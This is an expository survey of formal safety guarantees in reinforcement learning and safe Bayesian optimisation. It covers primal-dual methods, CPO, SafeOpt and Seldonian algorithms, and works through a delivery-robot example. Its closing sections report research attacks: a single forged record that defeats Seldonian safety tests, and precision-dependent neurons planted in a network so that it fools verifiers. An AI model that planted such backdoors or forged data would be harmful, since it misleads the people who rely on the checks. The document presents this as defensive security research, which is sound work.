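A theorem can have a correct proof and a sensible specification and still guarantee too little to be useful. In safe reinforcement learning, the guarantee is usually a convergence bound, which limits how far an algorithm can be from its target after a given number of steps or samples. The target is a policy whose cost is within the budget d and whose optimality gap is small, meaning it earns almost as much reward as the best policy within the budget. The delivery robot's operator needs to know which policy the bound covers and how large the bound is when calculated with the robot's own values.

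### Primal–dual methods

The most common algorithms penalise cost with a weight λ, or multiplier, by maximising a formula called the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

They are called primal–dual because they adjust the policy and the multiplier in turn. After each change of policy, the algorithm updates the multiplier with a step size η:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d))

This can only work if some multiplier leads to the right answer. For each λ, let D(λ) be the highest value of L that any policy can reach. D(λ) is never below the best reward achievable within the budget, because a policy within the budget incurs no penalty. The duality gap is the difference between the smallest D(λ) and that best reward. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) that the gap is zero if rewards and costs are bounded and at least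 one policy stays strictly under the budget.

The proof describes each policy by the share of discounted time it spends on each combination of state and action. Reward and cost are both weighted sums of these shares. For any two policies, there is a third whose shares are a weighted average of theirs. The problem therefore has the geometry of linear programming, although this is hard to see when it is written in terms of policies.

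Paternain and colleagues extended the result to neural networks, with a loss proportional to ε/(1 − γ), where ε measures how closely the network can imitate an arbitrary policy. Their convergence theorem also assumes that an ordinary learning algorithm gets within a fixed distance of the best policy for every multiplier. They acknowledged that the networks in use mostly cannot imitate arbitrary policies, because they output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions.

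### Why a good average does not cover the last policy

Even with the right multiplier, the algorithm may not settle on a good policy. Suppose the robot has two routes. The shortcut through the loading bay has a reward of 10 and a cost of 5, while the detour has a reward of 6 and no cost. With a cost budget of 1, the best policy takes the shortcut with probability 1/5, for an average reward of 6.8 and an average cost of 1.

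The two routes are equally good at λ = 0.8, since 10 − 5 × 0.8 = 6. Below that value the algorithm picks the shortcut, and above it the detour. With η = 0.1 and a multiplier of 0.75, the next five rounds are:

| λ | Best route | Cost | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | Shortcut | 5 | 1.15 |
| 1.15 | Detour | 0 | 1.05 |
| 1.05 | Detour | 0 | 0.95 |
| 0.95 | Detour | 0 | 0.85 |
| 0.85 | Detour | 0 | 0.75 |

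The cycle then repeats forever. The average over the five policies is exactly right, but none of them is the best policy. One uses five times the budget, and the other four use none of it and so give up reward.

For this reason, most theorems about primal–dual methods cover a mixture policy, which picks one of the policies from training at random. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that such a mixture satisfies the constraint only on average over the random pick. If the robot picks a policy at random before each trip, it drives through the bay on one trip in five. If the team picks one policy at random and installs it, there is a one-in-five chance that the robot drives through the bay on every trip.

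A mixture also requires the team to store every policy from training. The algorithm that Vaswani and colleagues analyse returns a mixture. If the policy may exceed the safety limit by a small amount ε, the algorithm needs on the order of 1/((1 − γ)⁴ε⁴) rounds, which is 10¹² for the robot, with γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1. Many of those policies would be duplicates. In practice, teams install the last policy instead of the mixture.

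Newer theorems do cover the last policy, or "last iterate". Most of the algorithms give the agent a small bonus for acting randomly, with a weight τ. In the two-route example with τ = 0.1, the best policy for a given multiplier then takes the shortcut with probability

1 / (1 + e^((5λ − 4)/0.1))

This probability now falls smoothly as λ rises, instead of jumping from 1 to 0. It equals one in five at λ ≈ 0.828, and the algorithm settles there if the step size is small enough. Lu and colleagues ran a similar test with two options. A standard primal–dual method kept oscillating, while their own method's optimality gap and constraint violation both went to zero.

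Guarantees for last policies have improved quickly. In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024), the number of updates required grows as 1/ε¹⁰ for tasks of fixed length. In Lu and colleagues' theorem, it grows as 1/ε^3.5, or as 1/ε² if the algorithm solves the problem for each multiplier almost exactly before changing the multiplier. At ε = 0.1, these formulas give 10 billion, about 3,000 and 100, ignoring constants that depend on problem size.

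Lu and colleagues also dropped the assumption, needed in many earlier proofs, that the agent has some chance of starting in every state. A robot that always leaves from the same depot violates this assumption. Their theorem applies to a table of states and actions, or to policies built from fixed features that describe the problem with an error of order ε⁴ or less, which is 0.0001 at ε = 0.1. It still doesn't cover neural networks.

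### Violations that cancel

A robot that learns on the real site can do harm before it has a final policy, so some theorems add up the violations over all K trips of training. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, compared two ways of doing this, where π_k is the policy on trip k:

Signed sum: Σ (J_C(π_k) − d)

Sum of violations only: Σ max(0, J_C(π_k) − d)

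In the signed sum, a very cautious trip offsets a dangerous one. The five policies in the table contribute 4, −1, −1, −1 and −1, which sum to zero. After a million trips the signed sum is still zero, while the sum of violations alone is 800,000. Theorists call such sums regret and want them to grow more slowly than K, so that the average per trip approaches zero.

Efroni and colleagues proved the stronger kind of bound, which counts only violations, for algorithms that solve a linear program covering the whole CMDP before every trip. For a robot with 10,000 states, 10 actions and trips of 500 steps, their first algorithm's program has about 5 × 10¹¹ variables, and a less computationally demanding version has 50 million. For the primal–dual algorithms, which are much easier to run, they could bound only the signed sum. They suspected that the weaker result came from a limitation of the algorithms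 rather than of their proof.

Müller and colleagues confirmed this in simulation, on a random CMDP with five states and five actions. The standard primal–dual algorithm kept violating the constraint for as long as they ran it. Changing its learning rate affected the speed of the oscillations but not their size. A version with a bonus for randomness and a damped multiplier stopped oscillating.

They also proved the first bound on violations alone for an efficient primal–dual algorithm, and it grows as K^0.93. The bound on the average violation per trip therefore shrinks only as K^−0.07, so halving it takes about 20,000 times as many trips. Their algorithm did better than this in the simulation, but with settings they had tuned by hand. With the theorem's settings, it needed a great many trips to show any benefit.

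The bound that Efroni and colleagues proved for their first algorithm shrinks much faster, in proportion to 1/√K, but it starts very high. For the robot above, with about five possible next states for each action, the bound is vacuous for roughly the first 50 billion trips, ignoring constants and logarithms, because until then it doesn't fall below the largest possible cost of 500 per trip.

### Theorems with no violations

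Müller and colleagues explain that an agent that knows nothing about its surroundings can't avoid every violation, because it learns that an action is unsafe only by trying it. Theorems that guarantee zero violations therefore need further assumptions. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) assumes that a safe policy is available from the start. For the robot, this might be to stay in the depot. The algorithm falls back on the safe policy whenever its estimates of the alternatives are too uncertain, and the number of times this happens grows only logarithmically. Safe Bayesian optimisation, which tries out settings one at a time, relies on an assumption about how smoothly the unknown cost varies.

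In these theorems, "zero violation" usually means that the expected cost of each episode is within the budget, so a particular episode can still exceed it. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) sets its safety threshold for each step instead of for the episode's total cost. This rules out a robot that avoids a forbidden bay for 500 steps and then parks there.

### How much data the robot would need

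In Vaswani and colleagues' sample complexity theorem, the amount of data needed with a small permitted overspend ε is of order SA/((1 − γ)³ε²). For a robot with S = 10,000 states, A = 10 actions, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, this is

10,000 × 10 × 1,000,000 × 100 = 10¹³

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator for safe reinforcement learning that runs up to about a million steps per second on a single graphics processor. At that speed, collecting 10¹³ samples would take nearly four months.

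The constants make the requirement far larger. The proof requires 64C/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples of each combination of state and action, where C is 72 times a logarithm. With the robot's numbers and a failure probability of a few per cent, C is about 7,000 and the total is about 4.5 × 10¹⁸ samples, or 140,000 years on the same simulator. Nobody tried to make these constants small, and an algorithm may well work with much less data, but the theorem gives no guarantee with fewer samples.

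If the policy must not overspend at all, the number of samples is of order

SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²)

where ζ is the gap between the budget and the cost of the safest policy. For the robot, whose safest policy costs nothing, ζ is 1 and the count rises to 10¹⁷. Vaswani and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can do better on the hardest problems of this size, apart from constants and logarithms.

Most of this sample requirement comes from seeking nearly the best possible reward as well as safety. The operator could instead apply the theorem that needs fewer samples, with a budget of 0.9. A policy that exceeds that budget by at most 0.1 has a cost of at most 1, as required, and 10¹³ samples are enough. However, its reward is now close to the best possible for a budget of 0.9, which may be lower than the best for a budget of 1. The difference is only 0.08 in the two-route example, but in other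 problems a slightly tighter budget can rule out most of the reward.

Later papers have extended these results. Liu and colleagues showed that learning without a simulator, in episodes of H steps, needs on the order of SAH³/ε² samples if the safety limit may be exceeded slightly, the same order as learning with no constraint. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) gives a sample count that grows in proportion to the number of constraints. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) replaces discounted totals with long-run averages. A robot that parks in the bay forever then has the worst possible average harm, no matter how late it gets there. But a long-run average ignores any harm that eventually stops, even if it lasts for the first million steps.

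### Constrained Policy Optimization

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) takes a different approach, which is to make small changes to the policy and limit the damage each one can do. Achiam and colleagues proved that the policy after an update satisfies

J_C(π_new) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε_C / (1 − γ)²

In this formula δ is a step size, not a probability of error. It limits the average difference between the old and new policies, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. ε_C is the largest expected change in cost, over all states, from letting the new policy choose one action and the old policy choose all the later ones.

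With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε_C = 1, the permitted overspend is

0.1414 × 0.99 × 1 / 0.0001 ≈ 1,400

The robot's cost can never exceed 100, so this bound is vacuous. An ε_C of 1 is not pessimistic, because it corresponds to about one extra step in the bay. If a single wrong action could leave the robot stuck there, ε_C would be close to 100.

The bound is so loose because it multiplies two worst cases. With γ = 0.99, the robot looks about 100 steps ahead. A small change in its behaviour can take it to different places, and the difference can build up over those 100 steps. The new policy may also be as bad as ε_C allows in every place it reaches. Together, these give the factor of 100 × 100 = 10,000.

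Reducing the step size δ helps, but the guaranteed limit on excess cost shrinks only with the square root of δ. The bound on total cost drops below 100 when δ is less than 0.00005. To guarantee that the cost exceeds its limit by at most 1, δ has to be about 5 × 10⁻⁹, two million times smaller than the original 0.01, and training would hardly progress. Achiam and colleagues wrote that an update that never exceeded the limit would also take steps too small to be practical, and they designed CPO as an approximation to it.

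The theorem also assumes that the algorithm solves each update exactly. In practice, the program uses linear approximations and estimates the costs from samples. Sometimes it exceeds the cost budget and no permitted update would bring it back within the limit, so it switches to a recovery step that only lowers the cost.

CPO still worked well in the original experiments. Achiam and colleagues trained networks with thousands of parameters to control simulated robots, including a four-legged one and a simple humanoid. The cost settled almost exactly at the limit in the simplest tasks and stayed close to it in the others. A primal–dual method usually met the limit by the end of training but often exceeded it before then.

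### What an expected-cost limit allows on a single trip

All the main guarantees above concern average cost, but a bound on the average also limits how often very bad trips happen. Costs are never negative, so by Markov's inequality the probability that a trip costs x or more is at most J_C(π)/x. With a budget of 1, at most one trip in 100 can reach the maximum cost of 100, which means spending the whole trip in the loading bay. For a robot that makes 200 trips a day, that still allows two such trips daily. At most one trip in ten can cost 10 or more, and there is no limit on how many trips include a single step in the bay.

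An operator who cares about the chance of any entry can instead set the cost at 1 for the robot's first entry into the bay on a trip and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the expected cost is then the probability of entering, so a budget of 0.001 allows entry on one trip in a thousand. Paternain and colleagues set a constraint of this kind in a small simulated world with two bridges. The agent had to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability, and it learned to take the safe one. A budget as small as 0.001 requires a lot of data, because the tolerance ε has to be smaller still and the amount of data needed grows as 1/ε².

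### Violations that researchers have measured

The theorems don't cover the kinds of neural networks used in practice, so the best evidence about those networks comes from experiments. OpenAI's Safety Gym (2019) gave researchers a common set of simulated tasks for such experiments, such as steering a robot past hazards to a goal. Its successor, Safety-Gymnasium, came out in 2023.

The usual limit in these tasks is a total cost of 25 per run. If each unsafe step costs 1 and a run lasts 1,000 steps, an agent can meet this limit while being unsafe in 2.5% of its steps.

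Tomilin and colleagues tested seven safe-learning methods and one ordinary algorithm, PPO, on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. They trained each method ten times for 500 million steps and counted it as safe on a task if its final policy had an average cost below 25.

| Method | How it handles cost | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 12% |
| PPOSauté | Adds a safety budget to what the agent observes | 25% |
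| PPOCost | Subtracts it from the reward | 50% |
| CRPO | Alternates between raising reward and lowering cost | 58% |
| P3O | Raises a penalty while the agent is over the limit | 71% |
| PPOPID | Adjusts the multiplier with a feedback controller | 79% |
| FOCOPS | Limits the size of each update, like CPO | 83% |
| PPOLag | Adjusts the multiplier with the basic primal–dual rule | 96% |

The methods' theoretical guarantees were a poor guide to these results. The title of the paper that introduced CRPO mentions a convergence guarantee, yet CRPO did only slightly better than subtracting the cost from the reward. The title of the Sauté paper describes its learning as "almost surely safe", but that method did worst of the seven. PPOLag did best, although it uses the basic rule that oscillates in the two-route example. These results show how little a theorem can establish about a system that does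 not meet its assumptions. They do not refute any of the theorems, because none of the theorems' assumptions hold for these networks.

PPOLag's safety came with low rewards. The algorithm had the highest reward of any safe method on only 2 of the 24 combinations of task and level, compared with 8 for P3O. But it adapted well when Tomilin and colleagues changed the limit to 15 or 35, which is good evidence that adjusting a multiplier works in practice.

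The final averages omit a lot of harm during training. In one task, a simulated humanoid has to walk without exceeding a speed limit. All four methods that Tomilin and colleagues examined were within the cost limit at the end, but three had exceeded it earlier. P3O's average excess over the whole of training was larger than the cost limit itself. PPOPID, whose controller damps the multiplier's swings, exceeded the cost limit less than PPOLag on every task where either exceeded it.

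The results also vary from one training run to the next. With two runs per method, the margin of error on the final scores was about 90% of the average, and it fell to 22% with five. On two tasks the first three runs happened to score similarly, which made the results look much more certain than they were. When the agents learned from camera images, they earned less reward and broke the limit more often. On five of the eight tasks they learned nothing useful from images.

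Other recent experiments had similar results. In *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), most algorithms struggled to find a consistently safe policy because training oscillated near the limit. With a fixed penalty, one method in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) either broke the cost limit or lost its reward on CarButton, a difficult driving task. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) reports a cost of 70.11 ± 72.96 for an agent that had to infer the constraint on a version of the same task. The spread is larger than the average, so the average is a poor guide to any single result.

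### The use of a loose bound

Researchers defend loose bounds by arguing that the bounds show what the error depends on, which is a good defence when the bounds are used to guide design. The CPO bound shows that the possible constraint violation grows with the size of each update, which is why the algorithm limits that size. It also shows that tasks with long horizons are much riskier. Efroni and colleagues' analysis of cancelling violations led Müller and colleagues and Lu and colleagues to design algorithms to stop the oscillation.

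The defence is strongest where a matching lower bound exists, as it does for the dependence on ζ in Vaswani and colleagues' theorem. Achiam and colleagues' paper gives no matching lower bound for the factor of 1/(1 − γ)² in the CPO bound, and a better proof might reduce it.

None of this helps the operator to decide whether a particular robot is safe. Testing the finished policy does, and it is far cheaper. If the robot entered the bay on 1% of its trips or more, the chance of seeing 300 trips in a row without an entry would be at most

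0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

So 300 clean trips are fairly strong evidence that the rate is below 1%, if later trips are like those in the test. The sample complexity theorem requires much more data because it guarantees in advance that the algorithm will find a nearly optimal policy in any CMDP of that size, while the test checks only one policy on one site. An observer can also record the true cost c during the test, while the theorem covers only ĉ.

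## Assumptions about the environment, the data and the machine

Theorems about learning algorithms, like the delivery robot's 300 clean test trips, are informative only under certain conditions, so the operator needs to know which of those conditions can be confirmed.

### Which assumptions a user can check

The operator can verify some assumptions before the robot starts work. Others concern what happens while it runs, so the operator has to monitor them by comparing the robot's behavior with the theorem's model. For a few assumptions, neither method is reliable.

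| Assumption | What it means for the robot | When the operator can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Known safe starting policy | The team knows one way of acting that does no harm | Beforehand |
| Strictly feasible policy (Slater's condition) | At least one policy costs less than the budget, with room to spare | Beforehand |
| Exact arithmetic | Rounding never changes a decision | Beforehand, if hardware and software stay the same |
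| Markov state | What happens next depends only on the current state and action | In use, and only partly |
| Fixed dynamics | Brakes, floor and traffic behave as they did in training | In use |
| Function class containing the truth | The method can represent the real relation between, say, speed and stopping distance | Neither, though data can sometimes refute it |
| Known smoothness | The team knows how sharply that relation can change | Neither from data alone, but sometimes from physics |
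| Honest data | No error or forgery has got into the records | Neither, in general |

Slater's condition is easy to check because one example is enough. The robot's budget is 1, and staying in the depot costs 0.

The Markov assumption is harder to check. Suppose the robot's state consists of its position and speed, but its brakes weaken when they are hot. The same state and action then lead to different results, depending on how much the robot has braked in the last few minutes. Engineers can test whether older measurements improve their predictions and, if so, add brake temperature to the state, but they will find only the dependencies they test for. People can also overlook an assumption for years, as they did with one about cache instructions in the seL4 proofs.

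### How SafeOpt decides what to try

Smoothness assumptions matter most when an algorithm has to avoid harm while it is still learning. SafeOpt, which Yanan Sui and colleagues published in 2015, is the best-studied example. It tunes a machine by trying one setting after another, and its theorem bounds the probability that it ever tries an unsafe one. Researchers have used it and its variants to tune robot controllers and deep brain stimulation.

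Suppose the operator wants the robot to approach the loading bay faster. The robot starts braking 2 metres before the edge of the bay. For each speed x, let f(x) be the distance between the robot and the edge once it has stopped. The operator requires f(x) to be at least 0.5 metres and knows that a speed of 1 metre per second (m/s) is safe, but does not know f.

SafeOpt estimates f with a Gaussian process. This statistical method takes a few noisy measurements and calculates, for every speed, an estimate μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x), which is small near speeds the robot has tried and large elsewhere. The calculation uses a kernel, a formula for how closely the values of f at two speeds are related. SafeOpt then draws a band around the estimate:

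μ(x) − βσ(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ μ(x) + βσ(x)

The scaling factor β sets the width of the band. The lower edge, ℓ(x) = μ(x) − βσ(x), is a cautious estimate of the remaining distance. SafeOpt also needs a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how much f can change per unit of speed. It adds a new speed x′ to its safe set if some speed x already in the set satisfies

ℓ(x) − L|x − x′| ≥ 0.5

Suppose L is 2 and, after one test at 1 m/s, μ is 1.5 metres and σ is 0.1 metres. With β = 2, the lower edge is 1.3 metres. The robot may go faster by (1.3 − 0.5)/2 = 0.4 m/s, so the safe set extends to 1.4 m/s. SafeOpt next tests the most uncertain speed among those that could be the best or could enlarge the set, and repeats.

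All of this is safe only if f really lies inside the band, at every speed and after every test. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, give formulas for a β that ensures this with probability at least 1 − δ. When the assumed noise variance λ is at most 1, one of them is

β = B + (R/√λ) × √(ln det(I + K/λ) − 2 ln δ)

R describes the size of the measurement noise, and K is the table of kernel values for the speeds tested so far. With noise of about 0.1 metres and δ = 0.01, the second term is about 3.7 after the first test.

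B is an upper limit on the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) norm of f. This norm is a number, defined by the kernel, that measures how strongly f varies. A curve with many sharp bends has a larger norm than a gentle one. The formula includes B because a function with a larger norm can differ more from the estimate between measurements. If B is 2, then β is 5.7, the lower edge is 0.93 metres, and the safe set reaches only 1.21 m/s.

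### Constants in place of β

As far as Fiedler and colleagues knew, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had replaced the calculated β with a rule of thumb, so the theorem does not cover any of them. Several used a constant of 2, 3 or 4.

To find out whether this matters, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10, for which the formula gives a β above 10. They first tested the band alone, with β = 2. For each function, they drew 10,000 sets of noisy measurements and checked whether the function stayed inside the band. On average, it left the band for 27% of the sets, but this rate varied greatly between functions.

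They then ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times on each function. On the worst function, 28.62% of the runs tried at least one unsafe setting. The average over all the functions was 3.95%, but a user cannot know beforehand whether the machine resembles the average function or the worst one.

| Version | Runs that never started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
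| SafeOpt with β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt with B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt with B = 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt with B = 20 (too high) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| Lipschitz-only method | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

Final performance is how far the function's value at the best setting found has risen from the safety threshold towards its true maximum. With the correct norm, SafeOpt had no unsafe runs, so the theorem's guarantee held when its assumptions were met.

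Rules of thumb such as setting β to a constant often invalidate the guarantees but may still produce usefully cautious behaviour, according to *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), and researchers who use a constant can point out that their robots worked. Fiedler and colleagues largely agree, provided that a few failures are tolerable and the user can adjust β by trial and error. But SafeOpt is meant for machines on which a single failure is very damaging, so its users cannot tune β that way.

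### Setting the norm too low or too high

Even when β is calculated properly, the guarantee still depends on B, the assumed upper bound on the function's norm. When Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt with B set to 2.5 on functions whose norm was 10, 1,338 of 10,000 runs on the worst function were unsafe, although the formula was supposed to limit this to 100.

A user might therefore choose a very large B to be on the safe side, but SafeOpt may then be unable to explore. With B = 20 in the robot example, β is 23.7 and the lower edge of the band is 1.5 − 2.37 = −0.87 metres. This is below the required 0.5 metres even at 1 m/s, which the operator knows to be safe, so SafeOpt can't add any faster speed. Repeating the test at 1 m/s shrinks σ so slowly that it takes six tests for the safe set to grow, and then only by about 0.01 m/s. In the experiments, setting B to twice the correct norm raised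 the share of runs that never started from 30% to 68%.

It is also unclear what counts as a large B. Mathematicians can describe the norm in several ways, for example as a kind of energy that penalises rapid oscillation. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed these descriptions and found none that turns realistic engineering knowledge into a number. For example, an engineer can explain why the robot's stopping distance shouldn't change abruptly, but not why its norm should be below 2 rather than 20.

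### What the alternatives assume

No algorithm can rule out violations without some prior knowledge, so the replies to the criticism of SafeOpt either replace the norm bound with another assumption or no longer aim for zero violations.

Fiedler and colleagues' own answer is a Lipschitz-only method, which uses the Gaussian process to choose promising settings but not to decide which are safe. If the robot measures a distance y at speed x, and the measurement error is never more than E, the method adds x′ to the safe set when

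y − E − L|x − x′| ≥ 0.5

The proof is that the true distance at x is at least y − E and cannot fall by more than L|x − x′| between x and x′. The conclusion is certain, not just probable. A badly chosen kernel or β can slow the search but cannot make it unsafe.

The guarantee now depends on *L* and *E*. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), in *PACSBO*, object that people usually don't know these either, and the 2026 review agrees that finding an upper bound on *L* is not trivial. Estimating *L* from trials doesn't solve the problem, because the trials themselves have to be safe. But *L* at least has a physical meaning, and Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2024), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest deriving it from physics or from detailed simulations. For example, a robot that brakes at *a* m/s² needs *v*²/(2*a*) metres to stop from speed *v*, so each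 extra metre per second adds about *v*/*a* metres. A brake engineer can therefore check that *L* = 2 is enough if the robot never exceeds 2 m/s and always brakes at 1 m/s² or better.

The Lipschitz-only method's excellent results in the table are a less reliable guide, because Fiedler and colleagues obtained L by evaluating each test function on a fine grid and adding 10%, which nobody can do with a real machine. There is also no theorem guaranteeing that the method will find a good setting, although it did in the experiments.

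Another reply is to estimate the norm from the measurements, but a finite set of measurements gives only a lower limit. With the robot's kernel, a true distance of 1.5 metres at 1 m/s shows that the norm is at least 1.5, but f could still have a sharp dip at some untested speed. In *PACSBO*, Tokmak and colleagues generate many random functions that fit the measurements and calculate their norms. The theorem assumes that the average of these norms, over infinitely many random functions, is at least as large as the true norm.

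In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) replaced this with the assumption that the true norm is like one more draw from the distribution that produced a set of random norms. They sorted 1,000 random norms and took a value near the top as B. B was too low for only two of 200 test functions. This is encouraging, but they had built the test functions in much the same way as the random functions used to set B. They also admit that the assumption amounts to being able to sample from the distribution that f really comes from, or to having a prior belief about f.

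Estimating B also weakens the guarantee. With the paper's settings, the estimate of B is high enough with probability 0.9, and the band then holds with probability 0.99, so the whole search is safe with probability at least 0.89. That bound itself holds with 99% confidence.

Tokmak and colleagues' method does avoid the worst consequences of a bad guess about the norm. On a function with a norm of 5, SafeOpt tried unsafe settings when they set its assumed norm to 1, and failed to find the best setting when they set it to 25. Their method found the best setting safely. It also tuned the controller of a real pendulum over 30 trials without a failure.

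Part of the improvement comes from estimating a separate norm for the region around each tested setting. This helps because functions often vary most sharply where the machine is unsafe. Tokmak and colleagues give the example of a system that multiplies its error by a at every step. After 100,000 steps, the error has shrunk to less than 0.01% of its initial size if a = 0.9999, but grown by a factor of about 22,000 if a = 1.0001. A norm that covers both settings is enormous, although the algorithm needs to explore only the stable side.

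Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, base their estimate on approximation theory instead. As the measurements get denser, the norm of the fitted curve rises towards the true norm at a rate that depends on how smooth f is, so the true norm can be estimated from the rise so far. If f is outside the function class, the norm grows without limit, which they consider easy to detect. But f must be somewhat smoother than the function class requires, and the measurements must be noise-free and safe to take. The method therefore suits a team replacing a slow but trusted control program with a fast approximation, since running the slow program on a computer harms nobody, but not a robot that can learn its stopping distance only by braking in front of the bay.

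Many recent methods still assume a known norm bound. *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (2025) notes that estimating the worst-case error of a learned model is impossible in general, and then assumes one. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also assumes one, along with enough prior knowledge to certify at least one safe policy at the start. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) drops the standard assumption about noise if the user can supply noise samples, but still takes the norm as known. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) proves that each trial is safe with high probability, provided that the trials start from a set of settings the user already knows to be safe.

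Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, make no assumption about f at all. Instead, the user chooses a share α of trials that may be unsafe. The algorithm keeps a running score, which rises after each violation and falls after each safe trial:

new score = old score + η × (error − target)

Here the error is 1 after a violation and 0 otherwise, η is a step size, and the algorithm sets the target slightly below α. A higher score increases β, which shrinks the safe set. Once the score reaches 1, β becomes infinite and the algorithm returns to the settings the user knew to be safe at the start. The violations therefore cannot far exceed the target, whatever f is.

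With α = 0.05, at most 5 of 100 trials are unsafe. The guarantee requires a safe starting point and either exact feedback on every trial or a known limit on how often large measurement errors occur. It limits how many violations occur but not how severe they are. A 5% rate may be acceptable to a drug company screening molecules if the side effects are mild, but the guarantee is no use to an operator whose robot might hit someone on its first unsafe trial.

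### Corrupted data and Seldonian algorithms

Many algorithms learn from old records instead of new trials, which avoids unsafe experiments but makes the result depend on the records. Philip Thomas and colleagues designed Seldonian algorithms for this situation. The user defines unwanted behaviour and sets a probability δ, and the algorithm must keep the chance of returning a solution with that behaviour below δ. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) describes an early use in digital marketing, where the guarantee was that a new policy would perform at or above a level the user had chosen.

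A typical Seldonian algorithm uses one part of its data to find a promising candidate and the other for a safety test. If the candidate fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" and the user keeps the existing system. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies this method to training language models. The data must be genuine, but the algorithm does not require their distribution to be known. This is an advantage over SafeOpt, which requires a norm bound.

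*Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Ozisik and Thomas, 2020) showed that a single false record can defeat several of these safety tests. The tests judge a new policy using trips that the old policy made. They weight each trip by the probability of its actions under the new policy divided by their probability under the old one.

Suppose the old policy takes a certain turn with probability 0.1 and the new one takes it with probability 0.9. A trip with five such turns has a weight of 9⁵ = 59,049. If the weights of 1,000 genuine trips add up to about 1,000, and someone adds one forged trip with five such turns and a perfect score of 1, the forged trip carries 98% of the total weight, so a dangerous policy appears to score at least 0.98. The test subtracts a margin for chance, but with 1,000 trips and δ = 0.05 that margin is only about 0.04.

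A false record like the forged trip can also arise by accident. Ozisik and Thomas mention hospital records that software extracts from doctors' handwritten notes, where a wrong drug name could have a similar effect. Deleting strange-looking records is risky because a rare but real event can look just like a false one, and rare events often matter for safety.

The remedy is to limit how large a weight can get, so that no single trip dominates. The repaired test is safe if the user knows an upper limit on the number of false records. This number is easier to judge than a norm, since a hospital can check a sample of its records against the originals. A sample can still miss a few deliberate forgeries. In the paper's NeurIPS meta-review (2020), the reviewer suggested warning casual readers that a mathematical guarantee does not replace a field's safety requirements, such as medical oversight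 of diabetes treatment.

### Networks verified in exact arithmetic

If the robot uses a neural network to recognise people from camera images, its team may want a proof that small changes to an image never change the answer. Programs called verifiers produce such proofs, but they usually treat the network as a function on real numbers. A computer uses floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, so it rounds after every step. In 32-bit arithmetic,

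2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ = 0

because 2²⁴ + 1 has too many digits to store and the computer rounds it to 2²⁴. In 64-bit arithmetic the answer is 1, and so it is in 32-bit arithmetic if the computer subtracts before it adds.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used this to find errors in networks they had not tampered with. They gradually changed the brightness of a picture until the verifier could only just prove that the network's answer was stable. They then searched the permitted range for an altered picture whose rounding errors changed the network's answer. The verifier had ruled out any such picture. Different ways of running the same network produced different rounding errors, so they had to search separately for each.

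These failures occur at the edge of what the verifier could prove, and most pictures are far from that edge. An attacker who can also alter the network has far more power. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, added small groups of neurons to a network that reads handwritten digits. These neurons compute sums like the one above and switch the network to wrong answers when the result reveals a particular precision or order of addition. One altered network was right 98.11% of the time in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% of the time in 32-bit. Another, running on a graphics processor, gave wrong answers when it handled one picture at a time and correct answers when it handled ten at a time.

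Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers, some in several configurations. All of them missed the network whose behavior depended on numerical precision, and all missed the hardest of three networks whose behavior depended on the order of addition. Missing the first is serious because changing from 64-bit to 32-bit arithmetic is routine. Missing the second is a weaker criticism of the verifiers, since that network never misbehaved in any of the eight computing environments tried.

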